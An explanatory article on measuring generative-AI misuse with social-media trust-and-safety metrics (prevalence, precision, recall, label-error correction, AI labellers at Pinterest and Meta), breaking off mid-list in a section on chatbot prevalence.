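# Measuring generative AI misuse with the prevalence and precision metrics of social-media trust and safety

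## How platforms began to measure harm, and what AI services share with them

Internet companies use the term "trust and safety" for writing and enforcing rules for their users. On social media, this mostly involves posts, videos and accounts that break rules against content such as hate speech, spam, nudity or terrorist propaganda. Since 2018, the largest platforms have regularly published figures on this work. The best known is prevalence, the estimated share of all activity that breaks a given rule. Another is precision, the share of items flagged or acted on that broke the rule. Companies also publish how many users appeal decisions and how often the company then reverses them.

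Generative AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, images or computer code on request, and some people use them to write malicious software, run scams or make sexual images of real people without consent. These are all forms of misuse, which means the use of an AI service, by its user or a third party, for a purpose that its rules or the law forbid. The companies behind these services police misuse much as social-media platforms do, and have begun to publish similar figures. Whether a figure means the same thing in both settings depends on how the company calculates it.

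### From rule to appeal

A large platform writes rules, detects possible violations, reviews them, acts on those it confirms and may hear appeals. *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (Schultz and Rosen, 2018), written by two Facebook vice-presidents, describes how this worked at their company. A policy team wrote the rules, which Facebook calls Community Standards. Software, staff and ordinary users flagged items that might break them, and a reviewer decided whether each item broke a rule and which one. In 2018 reviewers worked in more than 50 languages and dealt with the vast majority of reports within 24 hours. When they found a violation, Facebook removed the item, covered it with a warning screen or disabled the account. It also notified the police of credible and imminent threats to life. The person who posted the item could appeal, at first only in cases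 of nudity, hate speech or graphic violence.

Software later took over part of the reviewers' work. Rosen's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* reports that by October 2021 the software removed posts automatically when its confidence was above a threshold. Below it, Facebook could send a post to a reviewer, or leave it up and show it to fewer people.

A chatbot service has a counterpart for each of these stages and one more at the start, which is training. Because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, and not from users as on a social network, training can prevent some violations from being produced. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the sequence. A usage policy sets the rules, and training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. During a conversation, classifiers (models that decide whether an item breaks a rule)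 check for particular kinds of violation. If one detects an attempt to produce spam, for example, the service can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer entirely. For patterns of violations, the company can warn the user or close the account.

AI services also have human review and appeals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which trained staff assess a flagged conversation together with the user's behaviour over time. They may then ban all of the user's accounts, and the user may appeal.

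User reports carry over less well to AI services. Facebook received millions of them each week in 2018, because posts have an audience that can see and report them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also provides for user reports and outside notices, but usually the only person who sees a private conversation is the one who typed the request.

### Removal counts and the proactive rate

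The first published figures were mostly counts of removals. YouTube put out its first enforcement report in April 2018, and Facebook followed in May. *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (Rosen, 2018) reported that Facebook had removed 837 million pieces of spam and 2.5 million pieces of hate speech in the first three months of that year.

Such counts are a poor measure of harm. Schultz and Rosen gave the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Facebook recognises the link, it removes all 10 million posts. The count rises sharply because the attack was crude and easy to detect, whether people saw each post a few times or a few thousand times. Something similar soon happened with fake accounts. Facebook disabled 1.2 billion of them in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the next, an increase that Rosen (2019), in *An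 Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards*, attributed to automated attacks.

Counts also depend on what the company treats as one item. Under Facebook's 2018 rules, removing a whole post with four photos counted as one piece of content. By the end of 2021, the same removal counted as five, one for the post and one for each photo. The 2018 figures also left out accounts that Facebook blocked at creation, which it estimated would have added millions a day. Totals of banned chatbot accounts can be distorted in the same ways, since one person can open many accounts and a company can choose whether to count a blocked sign-up as a ban.

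Alongside the counts, Facebook published a proactive rate, which looks more like a measure of quality. It is the share of items Facebook acted on that the company had found before any user reported them. For hate speech, the rate rose from 23.6% when Facebook began reporting it to 38% in early 2018, 65% in early 2019 and more than 97% by October 2021. The rise reflected a real change in method, because in 2016 Facebook had relied mainly on user reports to find violations.

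The weakness of the proactive rate is that its denominator includes only content that Facebook acted on. If a platform removes 100 hateful posts and its software found 97 of them first, its proactive rate is 97% whether ten or ten thousand other hateful posts remain on the site. Rosen conceded in 2021 that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He was responding to press reports, based on leaked documents, that Facebook's technology was inadequate and that the company had misrepresented its progress. The 2018 guide had already included the same warning.

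The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. It goes up if users report less, and Meta's *Proactive rate* (Facebook's parent company took the name Meta in 2021) includes the caveat that better user reporting can push it down. Facebook also credits itself with finding a violating post when a user reports the whole page and a reviewer then finds the post, unless someone had reported the post itself. The rate would be nearly useless for a chatbot, because hardly anyone outside the conversation could report a violation. Nearly every violation the company acted on would be one it found itself, even if its classifiers missed most of the misuse.

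### How prevalence became the preferred figure

Facebook's first report already included prevalence, which Schultz and Rosen defined as estimated views of rule-breaking content divided by estimated views of all content on Facebook. Reviewers label a sample of views, and the company uses it to estimate the share for the whole site. Unlike a count of removals, prevalence includes violations that every earlier stage of enforcement missed.

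Facebook gave a fuller argument for the measure in May 2019. The company reasoned that content does harm by being seen, and that attention is very uneven, since some posts go viral while others sit unread for years. Sampling views accounts for this, because a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook compared the method to air-quality testing, in which regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant. Prevalence includes views of harmful posts whether detection came late, review took time, a reviewer made a mistake or nobody noticed the post at all.

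The measure assumes, as the 2018 guide stated openly, that harm within one category of violation is proportional to the number of views. That is plausible for nudity or graphic violence, where the viewer is the person harmed, but less so for a post that offers a gun for sale, where one view by one buyer may be enough to cause harm.

Facebook had meanwhile asked a panel of academics, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful, and the group published its report on 23 May 2019. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) lists seven members, chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, and notes that Facebook paid them a fixed fee in advance so that the money did not depend on their conclusions. According to Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group found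 the metrics reasonable and likened prevalence to how law enforcement authorities measure crime. The comparison also gave the group grounds to ask for more, because crime statistics cover offenders and unreported offences as well as victims.

Three of its 15 recommendations bear directly on AI services, and Facebook's replies show where the difficulties lay:

- The group wanted accuracy rates for enforcement. In Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the company answered that reasonable people disagree about some posts, which makes it hard to define a correct decision.
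- It wanted prevalence as a share of posts as well as of views. Facebook called the existing figure a "consumption metric" and the proposed one a "production metric", and replied that the second would need an entirely separate labelling effort. For a chatbot, whose output often has a single reader, production is the more natural thing to measure.
- It wanted the figures to take account of how serious a violation is. Facebook replied that a valid scale of severity across all kinds of violation and all countries would be hard to construct, as criminologists had found with crime.

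YouTube adopted the same approach publicly in 2021, when it began publishing its violative view rate, which it had tracked internally since 2017. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% of views for the last quarter of 2020, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. YouTube argued that removal times, another popular measure, can mislead because a video that stays up for more than a day and draws 100 views probably does less harm than one that draws thousands in the few hours before its removal.

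Both companies then brought in outside checks. Google, YouTube's owner, commissioned and paid for a review by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. After reading internal documents and interviewing staff, Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He did not have access to the underlying data or code, and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. The review's conclusion mistakenly gives the violative view rate as about 0.01%. The rate in its table is 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

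Meta chose the accounting firm EY, which had much wider access. Sarang wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that "no company should grade its own homework" and that EY received all the data it needed and spoke to dozens of employees. The testing took place between October 2021 and March 2022, according to a timeline from Meta (2023). EY concluded that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects", in an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*. EY gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled content correctly, and it cautioned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

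The advisory group had not audited the labels either. The design of these measures therefore has good outside support, as does the arithmetic in Meta's case, but the human judgements behind the labels have much less. A correct calculation would not remove a systematic error in those labels.

### Four basic measures

The early reports also contained little information on wrongful enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained in May 2018 that Facebook's first report ignored content taken down by mistake, and asked for the number of appeals that led to restored content. Facebook added figures on appeals and restored content a year later. In May 2022, three years after the advisory group had asked for accuracy rates, Meta committed to measuring and reporting the accuracy of its decisions. Meta's *Precision metric* now defines precision as the estimated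 number of actioned items that actually broke a rule, divided by the estimated total of actioned items.

Precision and prevalence are two of four measures that are easy to confuse. For example, a service might handle 100,000 messages, of which 100 break a rule. If its system flags 150 messages and 90 of those are real violations, it has flagged 60 harmless messages and missed ten violations.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Calculation | Result |
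|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Violations as a share of all messages | 100 ÷ 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Precision | Real violations as a share of flagged messages | 90 ÷ 150 | 60% |
| Recall | Flagged violations as a share of all violations | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Flagged harmless messages as a share of all harmless messages | 60 ÷ 99,900 | about 0.06% |

The 60 harmless messages flagged by mistake make up 40% of everything the system flagged (one minus the precision), but only 0.06% of all harmless messages. A company that wanted to look careful would quote the 0.06%, but a user whose account was wrongly closed would have more reason to care about the 40%.

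The four measures also differ in what a company must examine to calculate them. Staff can calculate precision by checking the 150 flagged messages. To calculate recall or prevalence, they must also search the 99,850 unflagged messages, which contain the ten missed violations.

In a 2021 announcement, YouTube appears to have confused recall with proactive rate. It claimed that automated flagging detects 94% of all violative content on the site, which, read literally, is a recall figure. But YouTube's enforcement reports cover removed videos and how the company first identified them, so the 94% is more likely the share of removed videos that automated flagging identified first, which is a proactive rate.

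A chatbot's prevalence can also be legitimately measured either before or after enforcement. Facebook's figure covers what people still saw after enforcement, whereas the 0.1% in the table covers every message, including those the system caught. If the service blocked all 150 flagged messages, ten violations would remain among 99,850 messages, a prevalence of about 0.01%, or a tenth of the figure in the table.

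### The proposal to extend reporting to AI

In a proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on 26 June 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that generative AI companies should issue transparency reports as social-media companies do. For each category of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm and report how often it occurred. It would also describe its safety filters and enforcement and assess how well each works. Besides misuse, the proposal covered harmful content that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person, and users who rely on wrong medical or legal advice.

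Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the debate about AI harms was taking place without data. Companies had long lists of prohibited uses, but outsiders could not tell whether those rules were enforced. Researchers can at least look at public posts on social media, but they cannot see people's conversations with a chatbot. AI companies had welcomed laboratory tests before release, but these cannot show how people use a product afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to object to the reports because of the cost, the legal and reputational risk, and the loss of a competitive advantage. They wanted lawmakers to require the reports if companies would not publish them voluntarily. They made an exception for models that people run on their own computers, because no company sees that traffic.

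They argued that measurement was feasible because a company could estimate how often a harm occurs from a small sample of conversations, and classifiers could narrow down what people have to read. This holds for common harms. At the 0.1% prevalence in the table, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten violations. But if a type of misuse occurs once in a million messages, the same sample would almost certainly contain none.

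Ranking Digital Rights' *Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* similarly calls for numerical enforcement reports modelled on those of social media. Some companies now publish part of the information sought in these proposals. Anthropic, for example, releases counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans every six months.

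## Prevalence: estimating the share of views that break a rule

On social media, prevalence is the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule. In symbols:

prevalence = Σ(C × Y) ÷ ΣC

Both sums run over every item that anyone saw in the period. C is the number of views an item had, and Y is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The company can read C from its logs, but someone has to judge each item to determine Y, so the company judges a sample and estimates the rest.

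Counting views can give a very different result from counting posts. Suppose 1,000 posts on a small site draw a million views in a day, and ten of the posts, or 1%, break a rule. If each of the ten gets 20 views, together they make up only 0.02% of views, but if one of them goes viral and gets 50,000, they make up about 5%. Facebook preferred to count views because content does harm by being seen. Under this measure, a company can also reduce prevalence without removing anything, by ranking a doubtful post lower so that fewer people see it.

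The result also depends on the rule. YouTube's violative view rate is a single rate for all its community guidelines except the one on spam. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* warns that the rate will rise if the guidelines expand to new kinds of content, and it would presumably fall if they shrank. A company's prevalence figures are therefore comparable over time only while its rules stay the same, and two companies' figures are hardly comparable.

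### A simple random sample

Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) reports that bullying and harassment made up 0.08% of Facebook views, or 8 in every 10,000, in the third quarter of 2022. The simplest way to estimate such a figure is to draw 10,000 views at random from the logs and have reviewers judge whether each one showed a violation. If eight did, the estimate is 0.08%.

A second sample of 10,000 might easily contain five violations, or twelve. For a share p in a random sample of n views, the usual 95% margin of error is

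1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.0008 and n = 10,000, the margin of error is about 0.055 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.025% to 0.135%. If the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is rough when a sample contains so few violations, and an exact calculation gives a lopsided interval, from about 0.035% to 0.158%. With either interval, the company could not tell whether bullying had doubled or halved since its last report.

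The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so making it 11 times smaller, from 0.055 to 0.005 points, takes about 120 times as many labels, or 1.2 million. Meta often publishes ranges about this narrow, such as 0.07% to 0.08%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes its ranges for the accuracy of removals as 95% intervals. If Meta's prevalence ranges are also 95% intervals, a simple random sample would require more than a million labels for each type of violation in each period.

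The accuracy of a prevalence estimate depends mostly on the number of violations in the sample. To get within a tenth of the true rate, a company needs to find about 400 violations, which takes about 500,000 random views at a prevalence of 0.08% and about 4 million at 0.01%. For its rarest categories, Meta has published only an upper limit. In the last quarter of 2021, it reported that terrorist propaganda, suicide and self-injury, and the sale of drugs and firearms each accounted for "at most 0.05%" of views on Facebook. It published no prevalence for child sexual exploitation.

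### Using a risk score to steer the sample

In the random sample above, reviewers judged 9,992 harmless views to find eight violations. Platforms already score content for risk with classifiers, and can use these scores to send reviewers the items most likely to break a rule. But a sample full of suspicious items is not representative, so selecting items this way can distort the estimate.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has published a detailed account of how it does so. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. Facebook had earlier released open-source software that also combined classifier scores with random sampling. Pinterest's procedure has five steps:

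1. The system lists every item that had at least one view that day, with its number of views, C, and a risk score, s, from the site's safety classifiers. An item without a score, such as a very new one, gets a stand-in value, for example the day's median.
2. It gives each item a sampling weight, w = C × (s + ε). The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a score close to zero has some chance of selection.
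3. It draws a fixed number of items at random. On each draw, an item's chance of selection, p, is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. An AI model compares each selected item with the written policy and labels it as a violation (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0).
5. The system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so that an item it was ten times as likely to pick counts for a tenth as much.

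The last step uses this estimator:

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ(C ÷ p)

The sums now cover only the sampled items. The numerator estimates violating views on the whole site and the denominator estimates all views, each up to the same constant. Because the weights in step 2 make p proportional to C × (s + ε), the views cancel out and each label counts in proportion to 1 ÷ (s + ε), which is close to one divided by the risk score.

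Suppose a sample contains 100 items with a score of 0.5, of which 20 violate the policy, and 100 items with a score of 0.01, of which none do. Violations make up 10% of the sample, but the estimate weights each item by 1 divided by its score, so each high-scoring item counts as 2 and each low-scoring item as 100. The weighted count of violations is 20 × 2 = 40, the weighted count of all items is 100 × 2 + 100 × 100 = 10,200, and the estimated prevalence is 40 ÷ 10,200, or about 0.39%.

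The system uses the score only to select items, not to label them. If Pinterest treated every high-scoring item as a violation, it would leave out violations that the classifier missed, and the measured rate would jump whenever engineers changed the classifier or its threshold. With separate labels, poor scores make the estimate less certain but don't bias it. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the scores progressively worse at separating violations from harmless items. The 95% interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

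Pinterest can also use the same sample to estimate prevalence separately for each country or part of the site. It stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each one, and can then apply the same formula to those views alone.

### When a risk score helps

The gain is easy to calculate with only two groups. Suppose 1% of views score high, and 7.5% of those show a violation, compared with 0.005% of the rest. Total prevalence is again about 0.08%, and the high-scoring group contains about 94% of the violating views. The company labels 5,000 views from each group. To estimate total prevalence, it multiplies the violation rate in the high-scoring group by 0.01 and the rate in the rest by 0.99, then adds the two.

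The high-scoring half of the sample will contain about 375 violations, compared with eight in the simple random sample. The margin of error falls from 0.055 to about 0.021 percentage points, which would take about 71,000 labels with simple random sampling. It does not fall further because each label in the other group represents 99 times as many views as a label in the high-scoring group, so a single violation among those 5,000 labels would raise the estimate by about 0.02 points. Nearly four in five samples will contain no violations from that group, in which case the standard formula gives a margin of 0.007 points, which is far too small.

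The gain depends on how many violations the classifier gives a high score. In the following table, prevalence stays at 0.08%, 1% of views get a high score, and the company again splits 10,000 labels evenly.

| Share of violating views that score high | Violation rate among high-scoring views | Violation rate among the rest | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 7.5% | 0.005% | 0.021 |
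| 75% | 6% | 0.02% | 0.040 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.055 |

If the classifier misses half of the violating views, the even split is no better than simple random sampling. A company that knew this could move about 9,000 of its labels to the low-scoring group, but the margin of error would still be 0.043 points. Sampling by risk score therefore works best for violations that a company can already detect, and a new kind that gets low scores remains about as hard to measure as it is with simple random sampling.

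Sampling can also rely too heavily on the score. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items and 10,000 labels, and varied how strongly the score influenced selection. Sampling by views multiplied by the score made the 95% interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Using the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate. By a standard approximation, the 10,000 labels then gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

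Pinterest's main production result is that using risk scores to choose the sample raised the share of violations in it by factors of 6, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. The number of labels needed does not necessarily fall by the same factors. In the simulation, the plain score nearly quadrupled the share of violations, from 0.5% to 1.9%, but the narrower interval was equivalent to having about 3.4 times as many labels. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how many labels it saves in production.

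Dobi and colleagues report that with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the system can usually detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence. They assume that errors on different days are unrelated, and they treat this result as a best case. Day-to-day changes often had less to do with sampling than with how the labeller interpreted the policy and which topics were popular that day, and a larger sample would not remove either effect.

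### How label error inflates a low rate

The margins so far assume that every label is correct. Label error, meaning mistakes by the people or models who judge the sampled items, changes the estimate itself. Let r be the labeller's recall (how many real violations it recognises) and f its false positive rate (how many harmless items it gets wrong), both as shares. Then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

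The first term is the real violations that the labeller recognises. The second is the harmless items that it gets wrong, and since almost everything on a platform is harmless, even a tiny f produces many of them. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, the formula gives these results:

| True rate | Real violations recognised | Harmless items mislabelled | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.095% | about 4.6% |
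| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.1% | about 0.11% |
| 0.001% | 0.0009% | 0.1% | about 0.10% |

If a labeller wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, a true rate of 0.1% is measured as about 0.19%, nearly double. A true rate of 0.01% is measured as about 0.11%, which is 11 times too high. A platform that cut violations by 90%, from 0.1% to 0.01% of views, would therefore see its published figure fall by only about 40%.

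When violations are rare, false positives can distort the estimate far more than missed violations do. A labeller that misses 10% of violations makes the measured rate at most 10% too low, however rare the violations are. The proportional error from false positives has no such limit, because it grows as the true rate falls. With these values of r and f, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 1%, and almost all of Meta's published prevalence figures are well below that. Pinterest therefore tunes its AI labeller mainly to avoid false positives, and has staff check any sudden rise in measured prevalence before trusting it.

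Some of these false positives may still matter to users. Pinterest's policy specialists find that they are mostly borderline and seldom innocuous. Pinterest counts them as errors anyway because the metric is supposed to reflect the written policy.

Having several people label each item reduces both false positives and false negatives. Meta's 2022 management report describes at least two reviewers for every sampled item and a third to settle disagreements, which amounts to a majority vote of three. If each reviewer independently flagged 1% of harmless items by mistake, the majority would wrongly flag only about 0.03%. In practice, several reviewers misjudge the same difficult items, so their errors are not independent. In Pinterest's tests on two sets of items labelled by specialists, using the majority of three reviewers instead of a single reviewer lowered the false positive rate by 1.9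 and 1.3 percentage points and raised recall by about three points.

### Correcting the measured rate

If r and f are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

For a measured rate of 0.19%, the correction gives (0.0019 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI models that grade other models' answers, estimating r and f from answers whose correct grades are known.

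For rare violations, a small error in f can make the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose a company checks its labeller on 2,000 harmless items and finds two errors. Its best estimate of f is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. With a measured rate of 0.19%, the corrected rate would be about 0.16% if f were 0.05%, and 0.04% if f were 0.15%. If f were 0.2%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. To estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would have to check about 380,000 harmless items. An error in r matters much less because it only scales the result.

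Negative rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendations by language models, applied the correction to a film dataset where one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the audit kept the uncorrected rates as its main results. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 checked examples for each of two test conditions. After correction, the 95% interval for the difference between the two conditions ran from about −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to show which was higher.

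A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating r and f separately. Staff check a random part of the sample by hand, measure how far the labeller's rate there is above or below the human rate, and correct the labeller's rate for the whole sample by that difference. A tuned version starts from the human rate and uses the labeller's results only to the extent that they agree with human judgement. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic method has a smaller margin of error than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

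But for a rare violation, neither method adds much to the human labels. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, and 10,000 randomly chosen items that staff checked by hand. It assumes there are enough AI labels to make their sampling error negligible.

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.062 |
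| Human and AI labels, Rogan–Gladen | 0.072 |
| Human and AI labels, prediction-powered inference | 0.065 |
| Human and AI labels, tuned version | 0.047 |

An unlimited supply of AI labels reduces the margin by about a quarter at best, and with the other two methods the company would do better to ignore the labels. They help so little because about half of the items this labeller flags are harmless. If the false positive rate f were 0.01%, the tuned version would bring the margin down to about 0.027 points, so a low false positive rate would help more here than any choice of formula.

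The correction also fails if r and f come from the wrong material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated an AI judge that graded one model more accurately than another. When the difference in accuracy was large enough, using the same r and f for both models gave a worse comparison than no correction. A platform would run the same risk if it measured its labeller's errors in one country or year and used them to correct figures for another.

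Pinterest deals with this by drawing its human-checked items with the same weighted procedure as the daily sample. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when the gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the system can detect. When violations are rare, even a small f meets the first condition. At a true rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 harmless items.

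### Meta's figures for 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, states that prevalence stayed consistent in most areas, but not for nudity on Facebook or graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) covers late 2025, despite its title, and describes two other changes. The table combines the two reports.

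| Type of content | Earlier prevalence | Later prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% (Q3 2025) | 0.09–0.11% (Q4 2025) | Reviewer training and workflow |
| Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% (Q3 2025) | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | Adjustments to detection |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Language models used in enforcement |
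| Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Graphic violence, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |

The rise in nudity on Instagram is the largest in relative terms, at about 50%. Meta attributes it to better training, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples, and not to any change in what people saw. The formula for label error shows that, if reviewers made no false positives, their recall would have had to improve from, for example, 60% to 92%, which would make the new figure more accurate. But the same rise would follow if they labelled just three or four more harmless views in every 10,000 as violations, which would make it less accurate.

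Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) also attributed a rise in graphic violence on Facebook to better training of the people who label samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave changes in training and workflow as the main reason for increases in nudity and graphic violence on both apps and in bullying on Facebook. In each case the increase was far too large to be sampling error, so readers could not have anticipated it from the published ranges. A company could prevent this confusion by having the newly trained reviewers relabel part of an old sample and publishing both the old and new results.

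Critics outside Meta doubt its prevalence figures for hate speech in particular. In January 2025, Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that removals on Facebook then fell by 79%, while prevalence changed little or not at all. It argues that this should be possible only if the removed posts would have had no viewers or the metric misses much of what people see.

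Alternatively, many of the earlier removals may have been mistakes, or the rule may now cover less than it did. The removed posts may also have had only a handful of views each, so that removing even a large number barely changed the share of views. But the institute is right that if reviewers fail to recognise hate speech, measured prevalence will be low whatever Meta removes. Regularly testing the reviewers against independent specialists and publishing the results would help settle this.

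The institute also objects that a tiny percentage can represent a large number of views. It estimates that Australian Facebook users see about 577,000 pieces of hateful content per 100,000 users each year, or nearly six each. Its worldwide total of 5.8 billion views appears to be an arithmetic error, because nearly six views for each of Facebook's more than 3 billion users would be over 17 billion. The objection is still sound. Prevalence is a share of all views, so it can stay steady while the number of harmful views grows with the platform's traffic.

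Another outside count shows the opposite trend from Meta's. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This does not necessarily contradict Meta, because the number of hateful comments can rise steeply while their share of all views hardly changes, and the group may define hate differently from Meta.

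### AI models as labellers

Pinterest used to have three people label each sampled item, and it took the majority label. It now uses language models that can also interpret images. The model receives the item and a policy description written with specialists, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

Pinterest's figures for the saving over human review vary. Dobi and colleagues report that cost was more than 10 times lower and labeling about 15 times faster, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the cost reduction at about 95%, or a factor of 20. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 30 times lower cost and 10 times faster turnaround. It compares against three human labels per item, which may account for part of the gap. Even the smallest of these savings was enough for Pinterest to start measuring prevalence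 daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

Pinterest checks the model against a "golden set" of items labelled by its policy specialists. A new metric goes into use only if the AI's results are close enough to the specialists' labels and to those of a three-person majority. Afterwards, staff label a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest keeps retesting the model. It uses the newest items in the golden set to check whether the model labels new kinds of content correctly. It also reruns the model on an old version of the set. Because the content and correct labels in that version haven't changed, a different result can indicate a technical fault or a change in the model.

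The tests have found large differences between models. On a golden set of adult content, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-5 with one prompt had a false positive rate 16.5 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's and recall 13.5 points higher. With another prompt, its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's and its recall 10.3 points lower. In later tests by Dobi and colleagues, a majority vote of three AI labels came closer to a single human reviewer. In one policy area, its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's and its recall 5 points lower, and in the other both were within a point. Three human reviewers had higher recall than three AI labels in both areas.

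These error rates cannot be used directly in the formula for label error, because the golden set contains roughly as many violations as harmless items, and Pinterest deliberately fills such sets with rare and borderline cases. If a labeller wrongly flagged 16% of all harmless views, the measured prevalence would be at least 16%. On ordinary traffic, where most items are obviously harmless, f must be far lower. A golden set can show which labeller is better, but measuring how far a labeller's errors distort prevalence requires checks on the daily sample.

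Human checks are less reliable if reviewers can see the AI's answer. In the audit of language-model recommendations mentioned above, the review form showed the AI judge's verdict to the person checking it. The audit acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreement. The measured error rates are then too low.

Meta is making a similar change. In March 2026 it announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. It is also moving enforcement to AI. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that the company planned to send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta had been using Google's Gemini, trained partly on earlier human decisions in appeals, and told employees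 to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This enforcement result does not show how accurately AI labels a random sample of views.

Using similar models to enforce the rules and to label the sample creates a risk that human labelling largely avoided. The violations that remain on a platform are mostly those that its enforcement missed. If the labelling model has the same blind spots, it will miss them too, and its recall on the sample will be much lower than on a golden set. Measured prevalence would then fall even if users saw as much harmful content as before. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models partly for this reason.

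The reported fall in nudity on Facebook in early 2026 shows why the separation matters. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement, and it may well be right. But the fall appeared in the first report after Meta said that AI would help to measure prevalence. The same drop could occur if the new measurement had a lower false positive rate, or if the AI used for measurement missed the same violations as the AI used for enforcement. Human reviewers could test this by labelling a random part of the same sample without seeing the AI's answers.

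## What to count when nobody is viewing a post

Most chatbot answers have one reader, the person who asked for them. A company that wants to measure prevalence on such a service has to count something other than views, and its choice can change the result many times over. Counting views works on social media because four assumptions roughly hold there:

- Harm reaches people through what they see, so more views mean more harm.
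- Reviewers can judge each item alone, whereas a chatbot user can spread a forbidden task over many messages that each look harmless.
- The company can sample all of its traffic.
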